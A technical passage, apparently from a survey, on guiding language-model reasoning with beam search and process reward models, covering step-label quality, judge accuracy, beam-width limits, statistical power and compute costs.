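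*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives an example with ten completions per cut. The task is to calculate 3x, then 2y, then their sum, for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The model's first result, 153,770, is 100 too low. A completion from there reaches the right total only if it recalculates 3x, so the first step should get a low soft label.

This method measures whether a particular model can reach the right answer from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model repairs it, as models often do with planted errors on easy questions, and a correct step on a very difficult problem gets a bad label if no completion succeeds. The hard label is especially likely to mark wrong steps as good, because it requires only one lucky completion in eight.

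The process reward model is usually a language model with a slightly modified task. In *Math-Shepherd*, it learns to predict a special token after each step, either "has potential" or "no potential", and the probability of "has potential" is the step's score. The method ranks whole solutions by their lowest step score, on the principle that one bad step ruins the rest. A related judge, the outcome value model, learns only from final answers and estimates the chance that a partial trace will reach a correct answer.

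#### How good the labels are

Human checks of automatic labels give mixed results. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used completion-based labels for a programming task, and people corrected 46 of 450, about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026) had a reasoning model label the steps of question answering with a search engine, and people agreed with 84% of its labels. A stronger model separately audited the labels, and its agreement with them depended heavily on the type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for search queries and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, although reasoning made up just 10% of the audited steps.

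*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model translates each step into Lean's language, and a step that fails the check is labeled incorrect. These labels can be wrong. For example, one mathematically sound step failed because the translation named a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

How the judge is trained affects the search results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) ran beam searches of width 4 with different judges and the same small writing model, Qwen3-1.7B. With twelve continuations per hypothesis, a judge trained on both step labels and final outcomes beat an outcome value model by 4.9% on MATH-500 and on a set of Chinese university-entrance questions. A judge trained on automatically generated step labels did substantially worse than either.

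### Several models as proposers and judges

Process reward models exist mainly for mathematics. Xu, Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative Beam Search*, wanted a judge for any subject that needs no training, so they had several language models score each other's steps. The score is perplexity, which for model i and a step s of n tokens is

PPLᵢ(s) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ(token))

If model i gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lower values mean that the model gives the step's tokens higher probabilities on average. The consensus score of a step is the negative of its average perplexity over all the models, and the score of a trace is the average over its steps.

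Because perplexity has no upper limit, one model's score can almost rule out a step. A step with perplexities of 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 9 averages about 3.2, so it ranks below a step that has a perplexity of 2 under all four models.

In each round, the search extends every trace in the beam with eight candidate steps and keeps the best four of the resulting traces. At first, each of four models writes two of the eight candidates. After that, model i's share of the candidates is proportional to exp(nᵢ/τ), where nᵢ is the number of its steps in the beam and τ = 0.1. This strongly favours the model with the most steps in the beam.

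The four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and Xu and colleagues used a different set for maths than for the other tasks. The second and third columns of the table are for runs in which only the best model for each task wrote steps. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are tests of logical deduction.

| Benchmark | Best vote by one model | Step search, judged by the writer | Step search, judged by four models | Full method |
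|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 69.1 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| MATH-500 | 43.2 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 80.2 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 83.8 |
| ProofWriter | 63.8 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| StrategyQA | 74.7 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| Date Understanding | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 |

Judging steps by the average perplexity of four models instead of one model's perplexity, with nothing else changed, added 5.8 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on Date Understanding. When the same model wrote and judged the steps, the search scored lower on average than a vote for every model tested. Having several models write steps helped mainly on the two logic tests.

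The paper reports an average advantage of more than four points over the best competing method, using the same competitor across a whole group of tasks. Against the best single-model vote on each benchmark, the advantage averages about 2.1 points and disappears on StrategyQA, though a user would not know in advance which model's vote is best. Xu and colleagues also tried the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model as the judge, which did nearly as well on GSM8K (74.5%) but much worse on the harder MATH-500 (35.8%).

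With three larger models of 20 to 34 billion parameters, the full method reached 80.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.2% for the best single model. The researchers expect little benefit when the models are very unequal or too similar, such as two generations of the same family. The method also has to run every model on every candidate.

Yun and colleagues ran a similar search with several reasoning models, but scored each partial trace by how probable it made the correct answer. This requires knowing the answer, so the method is useful for producing training data but not for answering new questions.

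### How accurate the judge must be

Step-level search needs its judge to be right at many steps, while best-of-N needs it to be right only once, when picking among finished traces. Suppose a search of width one makes eight choices between a right and a wrong step, and the judge gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. The search then stays on the right path through all eight only 43% of the time. If the judge is right 98% of the time, this rises to 85%. A wider beam can keep the right path despite some of the judge's mistakes.

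Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a judge has to be. They had CodeLlama-13B write programs for GSM8K problems and database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks. They compared re-ranking (best-of-N) with a tree search that extends the most promising partial program, finishes it several times and judges the finished versions. To control accuracy, they built an artificial judge from the known answers and inverted its score some of the time.

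Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge's accuracy was 80% or lower. Its results improved sharply at 90%, which the paper gives as the minimum for a worthwhile advantage. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, a question from Bird took 405 seconds, compared with 24 for re-ranking.

They then tried real judges, with and without the results of running each program. The table gives accuracy in percent.

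| Judge | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | GSM8K, re-ranking | GSM8K, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, program only | 58.3 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with results | 67.0 | 66.0 | 47.6 | 51.0 |
| Perfect judge | 71.0 | 76.2 | 64.1 | 73.0 |

Tree search had a statistically significant advantage only with the perfect judge, and only on Spider; none of the real judges gave it one. Because tree search is slow, its GSM8K figures come from just 100 questions.

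The 90% figure is a rough guide at best. It refers to how often the judge scores a right program above a wrong one on a fixed set of pairs. GPT-3.5 with execution results reached exactly 90.0% on the pairs from Spider, and tree search still lost to re-ranking there. GPT-4 Turbo reached 93.8% on GSM8K, but cost kept Chen and colleagues from running the search with it. Their search is slow mostly because it completes each partial program before judging it. A step-level beam search judges unfinished work, which language models struggled to do in the team's preliminary tests. Surveys still repeat the threshold. For example, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists 90% accuracy as a requirement for tree search.

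#### What later studies found

Purpose-built judges have not solved the problem. Yu and colleagues compared independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH with step-level beam search guided by process reward models or outcome value models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final trace is correct. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led sampling by more than 20% with one final trace, but it was behind at 16 traces and trailed by about 5% at 32. On the hardest MATH problems, it led by only 2.5 points with one trace and trailed by 37.8 points at 32.

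Coverage favours independent samples, because variety raises it and it doesn't measure the difficulty of picking the right trace afterwards. But the search used more compute, because it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept. To find out why searches failed, the researchers also completed the candidates from each round of an outcome-guided search several times. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, some round contained one or more candidates that could still lead to the right answer, but the judge dropped all of them.

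A larger pool of candidates can make this worse. The search picks the highest-scoring step, and with more candidates, that step is more likely to be a wrong one that the judge has overrated. *Mitigating Over-Optimization* calls this over-optimisation of the judge.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the process reward model made for it on 23 sets of maths problems. Final accuracy averaged 72.7% for best-of-8, 71.9% for beam search with four hypotheses and six continuations each, and 71.4% for a vote of eight. The difference between beam search and best-of-8 was not significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent traces was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model sometimes failed to select a correct answer that the language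 model had already written.

The judge's scores were also less reliable early in a trace. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is a serious weakness for beam search, because Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study of failed traces found that most first errors occurred in the first 30% of the text. The correlation was lower still on problem types absent from the judge's training data.

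One response, described in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), is to keep the alternatives that a beam search would drop for good, so that the search can return to them. Each time the method finishes a trace, it removes beginnings that it has already explored heavily and tries others. When the researchers replaced the strong judges used in their main experiments, the method still had the best average accuracy of those compared and came first on three of four tasks.

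## Setting the beam width and checking that search beats greedy decoding

A wider beam is less likely to drop the right hypothesis, but every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong step to get an undeservedly high score. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the width beyond which they expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. The formula depends on two quantities that nobody can observe directly, so people have to find a good width by trial. Telling a real gain from luck takes more questions than many published experiments use.

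### Why the highest of many scores is too high

Suppose a search has ten equally bad candidate steps, each with a true quality of 0, and the scorer's error on each one is random with a standard deviation of 1. Each step's score averages 0, but the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54, because it belongs to the step with the highest error. With 100 equally bad steps, the highest score averages 2.51. Dalal and colleagues call this effect overestimation bias.

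In their model, a search of width k samples k continuations for each of its k hypotheses, which gives a pool of n = k² candidates. Exactly one candidate is correct and has a true quality of μ_c. The other n − 1 are wrong and share a lower quality, μ_w. The scorer gives candidate i the score

Rᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where the error εᵢ follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. The correct candidate's score averages μ_c. The highest score among the wrong candidates averages approximately

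μ_w + σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

Write Δ for the quality gap μ_c − μ_w. On average, the correct candidate stays ahead of the best-looking wrong one only if Δ is larger than σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
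| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 |

The ratio Δ/σ is squared inside an exponential, so a somewhat better scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam. The limit applies to the size of the candidate pool, not to the beam width. At a ratio of 2, a beam of four hypotheses with two continuations each would be acceptable because it has only eight candidates.

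The widths in the table are too cautious even if the model is right. For a pool of 16, the term √(2 ln(n − 1)) gives a bias of 2.33σ, while a more exact expression in the same paper gives 1.77σ. With the more exact expression, a ratio of 2 allows a width of 5 instead of 2. The formula also counts any wrong candidate outscoring the correct one as a failure, but a search of width k drops the correct candidate only when at least k wrong ones outscore it. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their width as a lower bound on the safe one.

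### One search, two scorers

They tested the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects that include maths, medicine and logic. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generated the reasoning one paragraph-length step at a time, at beam widths 1 to 4. One set of runs ranked candidates by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model. The other used the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model, which was trained to score the steps of maths solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent with standard errors.

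| Scorer | Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
| Process reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
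| Process reward model | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Process reward model | Mistral-7B | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With a beam width of 4, scoring by perplexity changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points, while scoring with the process reward model raised it by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The reward model was trained on maths solutions but still improved accuracy on average across ten subjects.

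Llama's drop of 5.4 points is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two figures are independent, and Mistral's drop is about 1.2 times. The three gains from the process reward model are more convincing because each is about twice its standard error and they all point the same way. These ratios probably understate the evidence, because the standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects, which affect every width alike. Comparing widths within each subject would remove those differences.

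At width 1 the search selects nothing, so the two scorers' width-1 runs in the table are the same method run twice. Their averages differ by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the two drops are less likely to be due to chance.

The baseline is a single sample at temperature 0.7, not greedy decoding. The two are about equally accurate for many ordinary models, but not always. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, greedy decoding averaged 3.1 points more than a single sample on GSM8K. If greedy decoding had a similar advantage for Qwen2.5-7B on MR-BEN, nearly all of the model's 3.4-point gain would disappear.

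The experiment also doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred from the accuracy curves that the largest useful width was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model, then noted that the formula can produce both values. Finding the width at which the process reward model stops helping would have required wider beams, but at width 4 one subject with one random seed already took about a week on an A100 graphics card.

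### Whether noise can make search worse than one sample

The formula is meant to mark the point beyond which search starts to do harm. But its assumptions imply only that the best wrong candidate will often outscore the correct one, which does not mean that search does worse than a single sample.

For a pool of 16 with one correct candidate and Δ/σ = 1, the formula allows no search. A random candidate is correct 6% of the time, and the highest-scoring candidate is correct about 26% of the time. A search of width 4 keeps the correct candidate about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for four random candidates.

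In general, choosing the top-scoring candidate beats taking a single sample, which is a random choice, if correct candidates score higher on average and the noise is the same for all candidates. If the average advantage Δ were zero, all the scores would follow the same distribution and the correct candidate would come top as often as any other. Raising Δ only moves the correct candidate up. At worst, the scores are pure noise, and search uses extra computation to get the accuracy of one sample. The argument extends to many rounds as long as the score in each round favours hypotheses with a better chance of ending in the right answer.

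In a real search, a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates as well as more incorrect ones. The model makes larger pools look harmful because it assumes only one correct candidate regardless of pool size. If instead each continuation has a 25% chance of being correct and Δ/σ is again 1, the top-scoring candidate is correct 25% of the time with one candidate, about 45% with four and about 64% with sixteen.

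So if the drops for Llama and Mistral are real, something other than equal noise caused them. One of the two main possibilities is that the scores of wrong steps vary more than those of right steps. In the example with 16 candidates, doubling the standard deviation of the wrong candidates' scores cuts the chance that the top candidate is correct from 64% to about 18%, below the 25% chance for a random pick. The other is that the scorer systematically overrates some kinds of wrong step, such as fluent, plausible ones.

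*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* separates these two kinds of error by writing the score as the sum of true quality, a fixed bias that depends on the text, and random noise. Perplexity fits the bias term better than the noise term, because the same text always gets the same perplexity. Dalal and colleagues treat the errors as independent because the search samples and scores each candidate separately. But two steps that make the same mistake in slightly different words will probably get similar scores, so drawing more candidates does not average the error away.

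#### A possible bias in the perplexity score

Dalal and colleagues computed perplexity over the whole text, including the prompt, which may have introduced its own bias towards wordy steps. Models usually assign much lower probabilities to a prompt's tokens than to tokens they have just generated, so each extra token of reasoning tends to raise the average log-probability, whatever its content. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −5, and two candidates have added 50 and 100 tokens of reasoning with an average of −0.3. Their scores are −3.43 and −2.65, so the longer one ranks higher even though the reasoning in both is equally predictable. The paper does not give the lengths of the selected traces, so this remains a guess.

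The individual cases in the paper are compatible with either kind of error. On one biology question, Mistral's search chose answer C, with a score of −3.0405, over the correct answer, A, with −3.0496, a margin of 0.009. (The log entry probably records the final choice between finished answers, since a beam of four would otherwise have kept both.) In 25 questions that a single sample got right and the search got wrong, Dalal and colleagues found that the wrong path consistently had the better score. The difference is between 1.2 and 3.9 in the four cases they print. A search that maximises a score will nearly always return a better-scoring path than an unselected sample, whether the path is right or wrong, so these differences don't establish that the score is misleading, even though they look too large to be chance. Testing that would require the matching figures for questions that only the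 search got right, which the paper doesn't include.

#### Evidence from other scorers

Process reward models can also give too much credit to steps that are plausible but wrong, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), and a search can then keep expanding a flawed partial solution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes a limit on best-of-N accuracy that more samples cannot remove. With a perfect scorer, accuracy rises to the share of questions for which the model has produced at least one right answer, but with a scorer that only follows how common each answer is, it stops at the share whose most common answer is right. Real reward models fall between the two, depending on how well they rank answers.

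*Mitigating Over-Optimization* describes a search guided by a process reward model on 100 problems from MATH-500, with random errors added to the model's scores. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy by 12.7% relative to the same search without them, and errors with a standard deviation of 3 lowered it by 16.9%. The loss seems to level off, as it should if a search with useless scores chooses at random. The sample is small, though, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 appeared to improve accuracy by two points, probably by luck.

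The same work proposes a remedy for errors that similar candidates share. Instead of keeping the m candidates with the highest total score, the search chooses a set q that maximises

total score of q − B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs in q)

where B sets how much the search distrusts the judge. The sum also counts each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1. Similarity comes from the judge's internal representation of each trace, so the method penalises candidates that the judge would tend to misjudge in the same way. On GSM8K and MATH-500, this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +4.4 points compared with keeping the highest scores, and added 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates. The paper's summary figure, an average improvement of 17% to 35%, is relative and owes a lot to two AIME sets of 30 problems, where going from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as doubling.

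### Why probability helped in other experiments

Searching by the model's own probability did not help on MR-BEN but had some success elsewhere. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' BeamVar runs beat greedy decoding on GSM8K with Llama-2. Several differences between the experiments could explain the mixed results.

Forced text is the most principled explanation, because it can contradict a wrong value and lower that value's score. In the MR-BEN runs, the model itself wrote everything after the prompt. A model usually continues consistently with its own mistakes, so the probability it assigns to the text rarely reveals them. But forced text can't be the whole explanation, because BeamVar got its best GSM8K score with text-davinci-003 from an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, with hardly any forced text.

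BeamVar also selects after every token. Dalal and colleagues sampled whole paragraphs at temperature 0.7 and then compared the paragraphs' average scores, so a single bad token had little effect. VAR, which samples whole values, is closer to their search, but it also did poorly on the standard benchmarks.

The tasks probably matter more than either of these. An improbable token in arithmetic is often a mistake, but a false statement in biology or medicine can be as fluent as a true one. Talwar and colleagues found that keeping the most probable partial traces helped on MATH-500 but hurt on the science questions of GPQA. *Mitigating Over-Optimization* compares scorers only on maths, where probability-based search and search with a process reward model both beat greedy decoding in every row. Each method gets a total of 16 or 64 candidates. The probability-based search keeps them all as its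 beam, while the search with a process reward model keeps a quarter of them and samples four continuations for each.

| Model | Test | Greedy | Probability, width 16 | Probability, width 64 | Process reward model, width 4 | Process reward model, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.6 |
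| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 84.1 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 63.2 | 66.4 |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates helped the search with a process reward model in all four rows, though by only 0.1 points in one of them. The probability-based search gained in two rows and lost in two. Dalal and colleagues predict this kind of pattern, in which a better scorer supports a wider search. The probability-based search at width 64 still beat greedy decoding in every row, so on maths a wide beam with a mediocre scorer mostly wasted computation rather than falling below greedy decoding.

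### Choosing a width

A beam of 2 is the safest starting point because it shows whether the scorer is any good before the search uses much compute. The number of continuations is set separately and also affects the result. If one continuation in ten is on the right track, a pool of four contains none 66% of the time, and a pool of sixteen 19% of the time. Once the pool is likely to contain one, adding more continuations mainly tests the scorer. When Yu and colleagues kept eight hypotheses and increased the number of candidates, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared 4, 8 and 12 continuations per hypothesis and found that accuracy varied more with that number when the scorer had learned from automatically generated step labels.

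#### What score margins can reveal

The gap between the two highest scores in each selection is worth recording before any comparison, and measuring it requires no correct answers. Dalal and colleagues measured this gap for 2,770 selections by the perplexity search in high-school biology, where width 4 scored 59.7% and a single sample scored 63.0%. The top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of the selections, which Dalal and colleagues take as a sign that the selection was close to random.

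A margin of 0.1 means little until it is compared with the overall spread of the scores. A small margin can be harmless, because two nearly identical candidates get nearly identical scores and either choice is fine. Margins also shrink as the pool grows, even with a good scorer. More importantly, a large margin doesn't show that the scorer is right, since a bad scorer may give much higher scores to fluent wrong steps. If a few dozen questions with known answers are available, a better test is to measure how often the scorer ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one for the same question. If the rate is 50% or below, no beam width will help.

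When a search ranks answers by probability, scoring the greedy answer with the same formula also helps to detect search errors. If the beam's answer scores lower, the search has missed a better-scoring answer, and a wider beam might fix this. Comparisons with other methods need the same check, because beam search does not always find very probable text. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), beam search's outputs often had much lower total log-probabilities than those of best-of-N or power sampling, especially for Qwen models, apparently because the beam search outputs were longer.

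#### Comparing width 2 with width 1

The next step is to compare width 2, width 1 and greedy decoding on the same questions. Dalal and colleagues suggest that if width 2 brings no improvement on a small validation set, the scorer is too noisy for a wider search. That rule is a reasonable way to save money, but a small set can easily miss a real gain. Wider beams also sometimes succeed where narrow ones fail. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports beam searches on open-ended tasks, with a language model scoring partial responses from 0 to 100 against a rubric. The searches kept 1, 2 or 5 hypotheses out of 4, 8 or 20 candidates, and the larger settings did better in every case. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the smaller settings in particular did worse than generating a single response.

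The trial questions should resemble the ones the search will be used on. Yu and colleagues trained an outcome value model and tested it on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. With 32 final traces, the search scored 23.9 points below independent sampling when the training data included that level and 32.8 points below when it didn't.

### How many questions the comparison needs

Suppose greedy decoding gets 70% of questions right and a search gets 75%. If each method answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per method is

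(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is really there. Here the result is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 questions for each method.

Running both methods on the same questions takes far fewer. Questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If d is the share of questions that exactly one method gets right, the number needed is

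(1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the search alone solves 10% of the questions and greedy decoding alone solves 5%, d is 0.15 and the test needs about 470 questions. For the same gain, the test needs more questions when the methods disagree more often. If those shares are 20% and 15%, the gain is still five points, but d is 0.35 and the test needs about 1,100 questions.

| Real gain | Questions needed, 15% disagreement | Questions needed, 35% disagreement |
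|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 270 |
| 5 points | 470 | 1,100 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 6,900 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, which is enough to reliably detect gains of about three points or more if search and greedy decoding disagree on 15% of them. Many reported gains from beam search on GSM8K are smaller. With 100 questions, as in the text-davinci-003 experiments, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 11 points.

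*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this kind of calculation to 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, but eleven pairs still had too few questions to resolve the differences shown on the leaderboard.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake. Common calculators, including G\*Power and R's pwr package, return the number of questions per group for separate samples. A user may try to adapt this number to paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the methods, which gives about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

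#### Testing the disagreements

Once the answers are in, count the questions that only the search got right (b) and those that only greedy decoding got right (c). If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard method, computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant. On 470 questions with the rates above, b is 47 and c is about 23, so z is about 2.9. On 200 questions, b would be 20 and c would be 10. The gain is the same five points, but z is only 1.83, and an exact calculation with coin tosses gives a p-value of 0.10.

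The exact calculation is the better choice when there are few disagreements. According to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), it needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six tosses do so 3.1% of the time. On a set of 60 tasks, the observed gain must therefore be at least ten points to be significant. If the real gain is five points, a test on 60 tasks will find it only 7.9% of the time.

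A result that isn't significant on a small set of questions is weak evidence that search doesn't help. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about methods for answering questions about long videos, where reported gains are 1 to 5 points. With 200 questions, the smallest gain its comparisons could reliably detect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, and using 900 questions roughly halved that minimum.

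A search that samples can solve a question on one run and fail on the next, which inflates the number of disagreements between methods. Running each method with several random seeds and averaging the results for each question reduces this effect. The averages can fall between right and wrong, so a paired t-test or a bootstrap (repeatedly redrawing the questions at random) replaces McNemar's test. Results on questions within a subject can also be correlated, so they provide less information than results on the same number of unrelated questions. When Kotawala allowed for this on MMLU-Pro, a large multi-subject benchmark, the number of neighbouring pairs in the top ten with too few questions to tell them apart rose from four out of nine to six.

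Anyone who tries several beam widths should choose one on the trial questions and then compare it with greedy decoding on new questions. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, so a comparison on the trial questions would tend to overstate the benefit of search.

The result also applies only to the model that was tested. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a stronger model's wrong answers pass a judge's fixed threshold more often than a weaker model's do. In a comparison of 19 reward models, this difference disappeared after the researchers readjusted the threshold. A judge that supports a beam of four for one model may therefore need to be measured again when a stronger model generates the answers.

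## Spending a fixed compute budget: beam search, independent samples or longer reasoning

Doubling the width of a beam roughly doubles the text the model has to generate. The same compute could instead produce more independent samples or a longer line of reasoning, so a search is worth running only if it beats those alternatives at equal compute. This is hard to check because researchers measure compute in different ways, and some measures leave out most of what a search uses.

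### What a search uses up

In a made-up example, a question has 200 tokens and each reasoning trace has 20 steps of 25 tokens. Best-of-16 generates 16 complete traces, and a process reward model scores each one at the end. A beam search with four hypotheses and four continuations of each generates the same number of tokens, but it runs the reward model on 16 candidates after every step.

| | One trace | Best-of-16 | Beam search |
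|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Scorer calls | 0 | 16 | 320 |
| Tokens the scorer reads, nothing stored | 0 | 11,200 | 148,000 |
| Tokens the scorer reads, prefixes stored | 0 | 8,200 | 8,200 |

If the software stores nothing, the scorer must read each trace from the beginning at every step, which is 13 times as much reading as for best-of-16. Serving software can avoid this by keeping the intermediate results a model computes for each token in a key-value cache. Texts with the same beginning can share one copy of those results, so the scorer only processes the new step. Sharing also saves memory. In the last round of the example, beam search needs stored results for at most 2,500 of the writer's tokens, while best-of-16 ends up storing them for 8,200.

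Waiting time has to be measured separately from total compute. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, distinguish total tokens from sequential tokens, which the model can only write one after another. Sixteen independent traces can run in parallel, so their sequential count is the length of the longest one. The beam search in the example has a similar sequential count, but it also pauses 20 times to wait for the slowest candidate and then the scorer.

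#### The cost of BeamVar and VAR

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the compute used by their template searches on ten AQuA questions with Llama-2 13B Chat by adding up the length of the whole text each time the model ran.

| Method | Tokens processed per question | Relative to ordinary greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Template, greedy | 27,222 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 48,568 | 1 |
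| Template, BeamVar | 70,258 | 1.45 |
| Template, VAR | 77,814 | 1.60 |
| Greedy decoding with two worked examples | 85,241 | 1.76 |

Greedy decoding in the same template is the fairer baseline for the searches. BeamVar processed 2.6 times as many tokens as this baseline, and VAR 2.9 times as many. BeamVar's average gain over it was only 0.8 points on the seven standard tasks with Llama-2, which is small for that many extra tokens.

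The count assumes that the software stores nothing between tokens, so a 200-token answer to a 100-token question counts as about 40,000 tokens, although a model with a cache processes only 300. The count also grows faster than the length of the text, so cutting that answer to 150 tokens would reduce the count by about a third. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues attribute the template's saving to the forced text, which the program inserts without running the model for each token. But the template has little forced text after the question, so shorter reasoning probably accounts for much of the saving. The count overstates the computation needed for worked examples because it includes them again for every token of the answer. A server can process them once and reuse the stored results for the next question.

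Both searches use somewhat less compute than two ordinary greedy decoding traces. A vote between two samples is about as accurate as a single sample, so voting is an easy baseline for search to beat at this budget. Larger budgets are a harder test for search.

### Beam search against independent samples

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with best-of-N at equal budgets, from 4 to 256 generations. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets and on harder questions. Elsewhere it could fall behind, because it selected more strongly for steps that the scorer overrated. Choosing the method and its settings by question difficulty nearly outperformed best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. The budgets counted beams and samples but not the extra scorer calls.

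*Think Hard Only When Needed* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that work from this period, including a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues, also showed that a small model with enough extra compute can perform nearly as well as a much larger one, or better.

In *ThinkBooster*, Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included the scorer's computation in the total. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, on MATH-500, a set of olympiad problems and a set of Chinese university-entrance questions. The vote and best-of-N used eight samples, and the beam search kept five hypotheses. The last column gives the estimated computation as a multiple of the computation for one trace.

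| Method | MATH-500 | Olympiad | University entrance | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 83.2 | 39.3 | 68.6 | 1 |
| Vote | 86.4 | 44.7 | 72.4 | 7 |
| Best-of-8, process reward model | 87.4 | 45.9 | 74.4 | 16–17 |
| Beam search, perplexity | 85.3 | 42.6 | 69.9 | 59–72 |
| Beam search, process reward model | 87.2 | 47.6 | 75.6 | 272–409 |

Beam search with the reward model scored highest on two of the three sets, but it used 17 to 24 times as much computation as best-of-8 and scored at most 1.7 points higher. The standard deviations of these scores over three runs were 0.3 to 1.0 points. Beam search by perplexity scored lower than a plain vote on all three sets and used about nine times as much computation.

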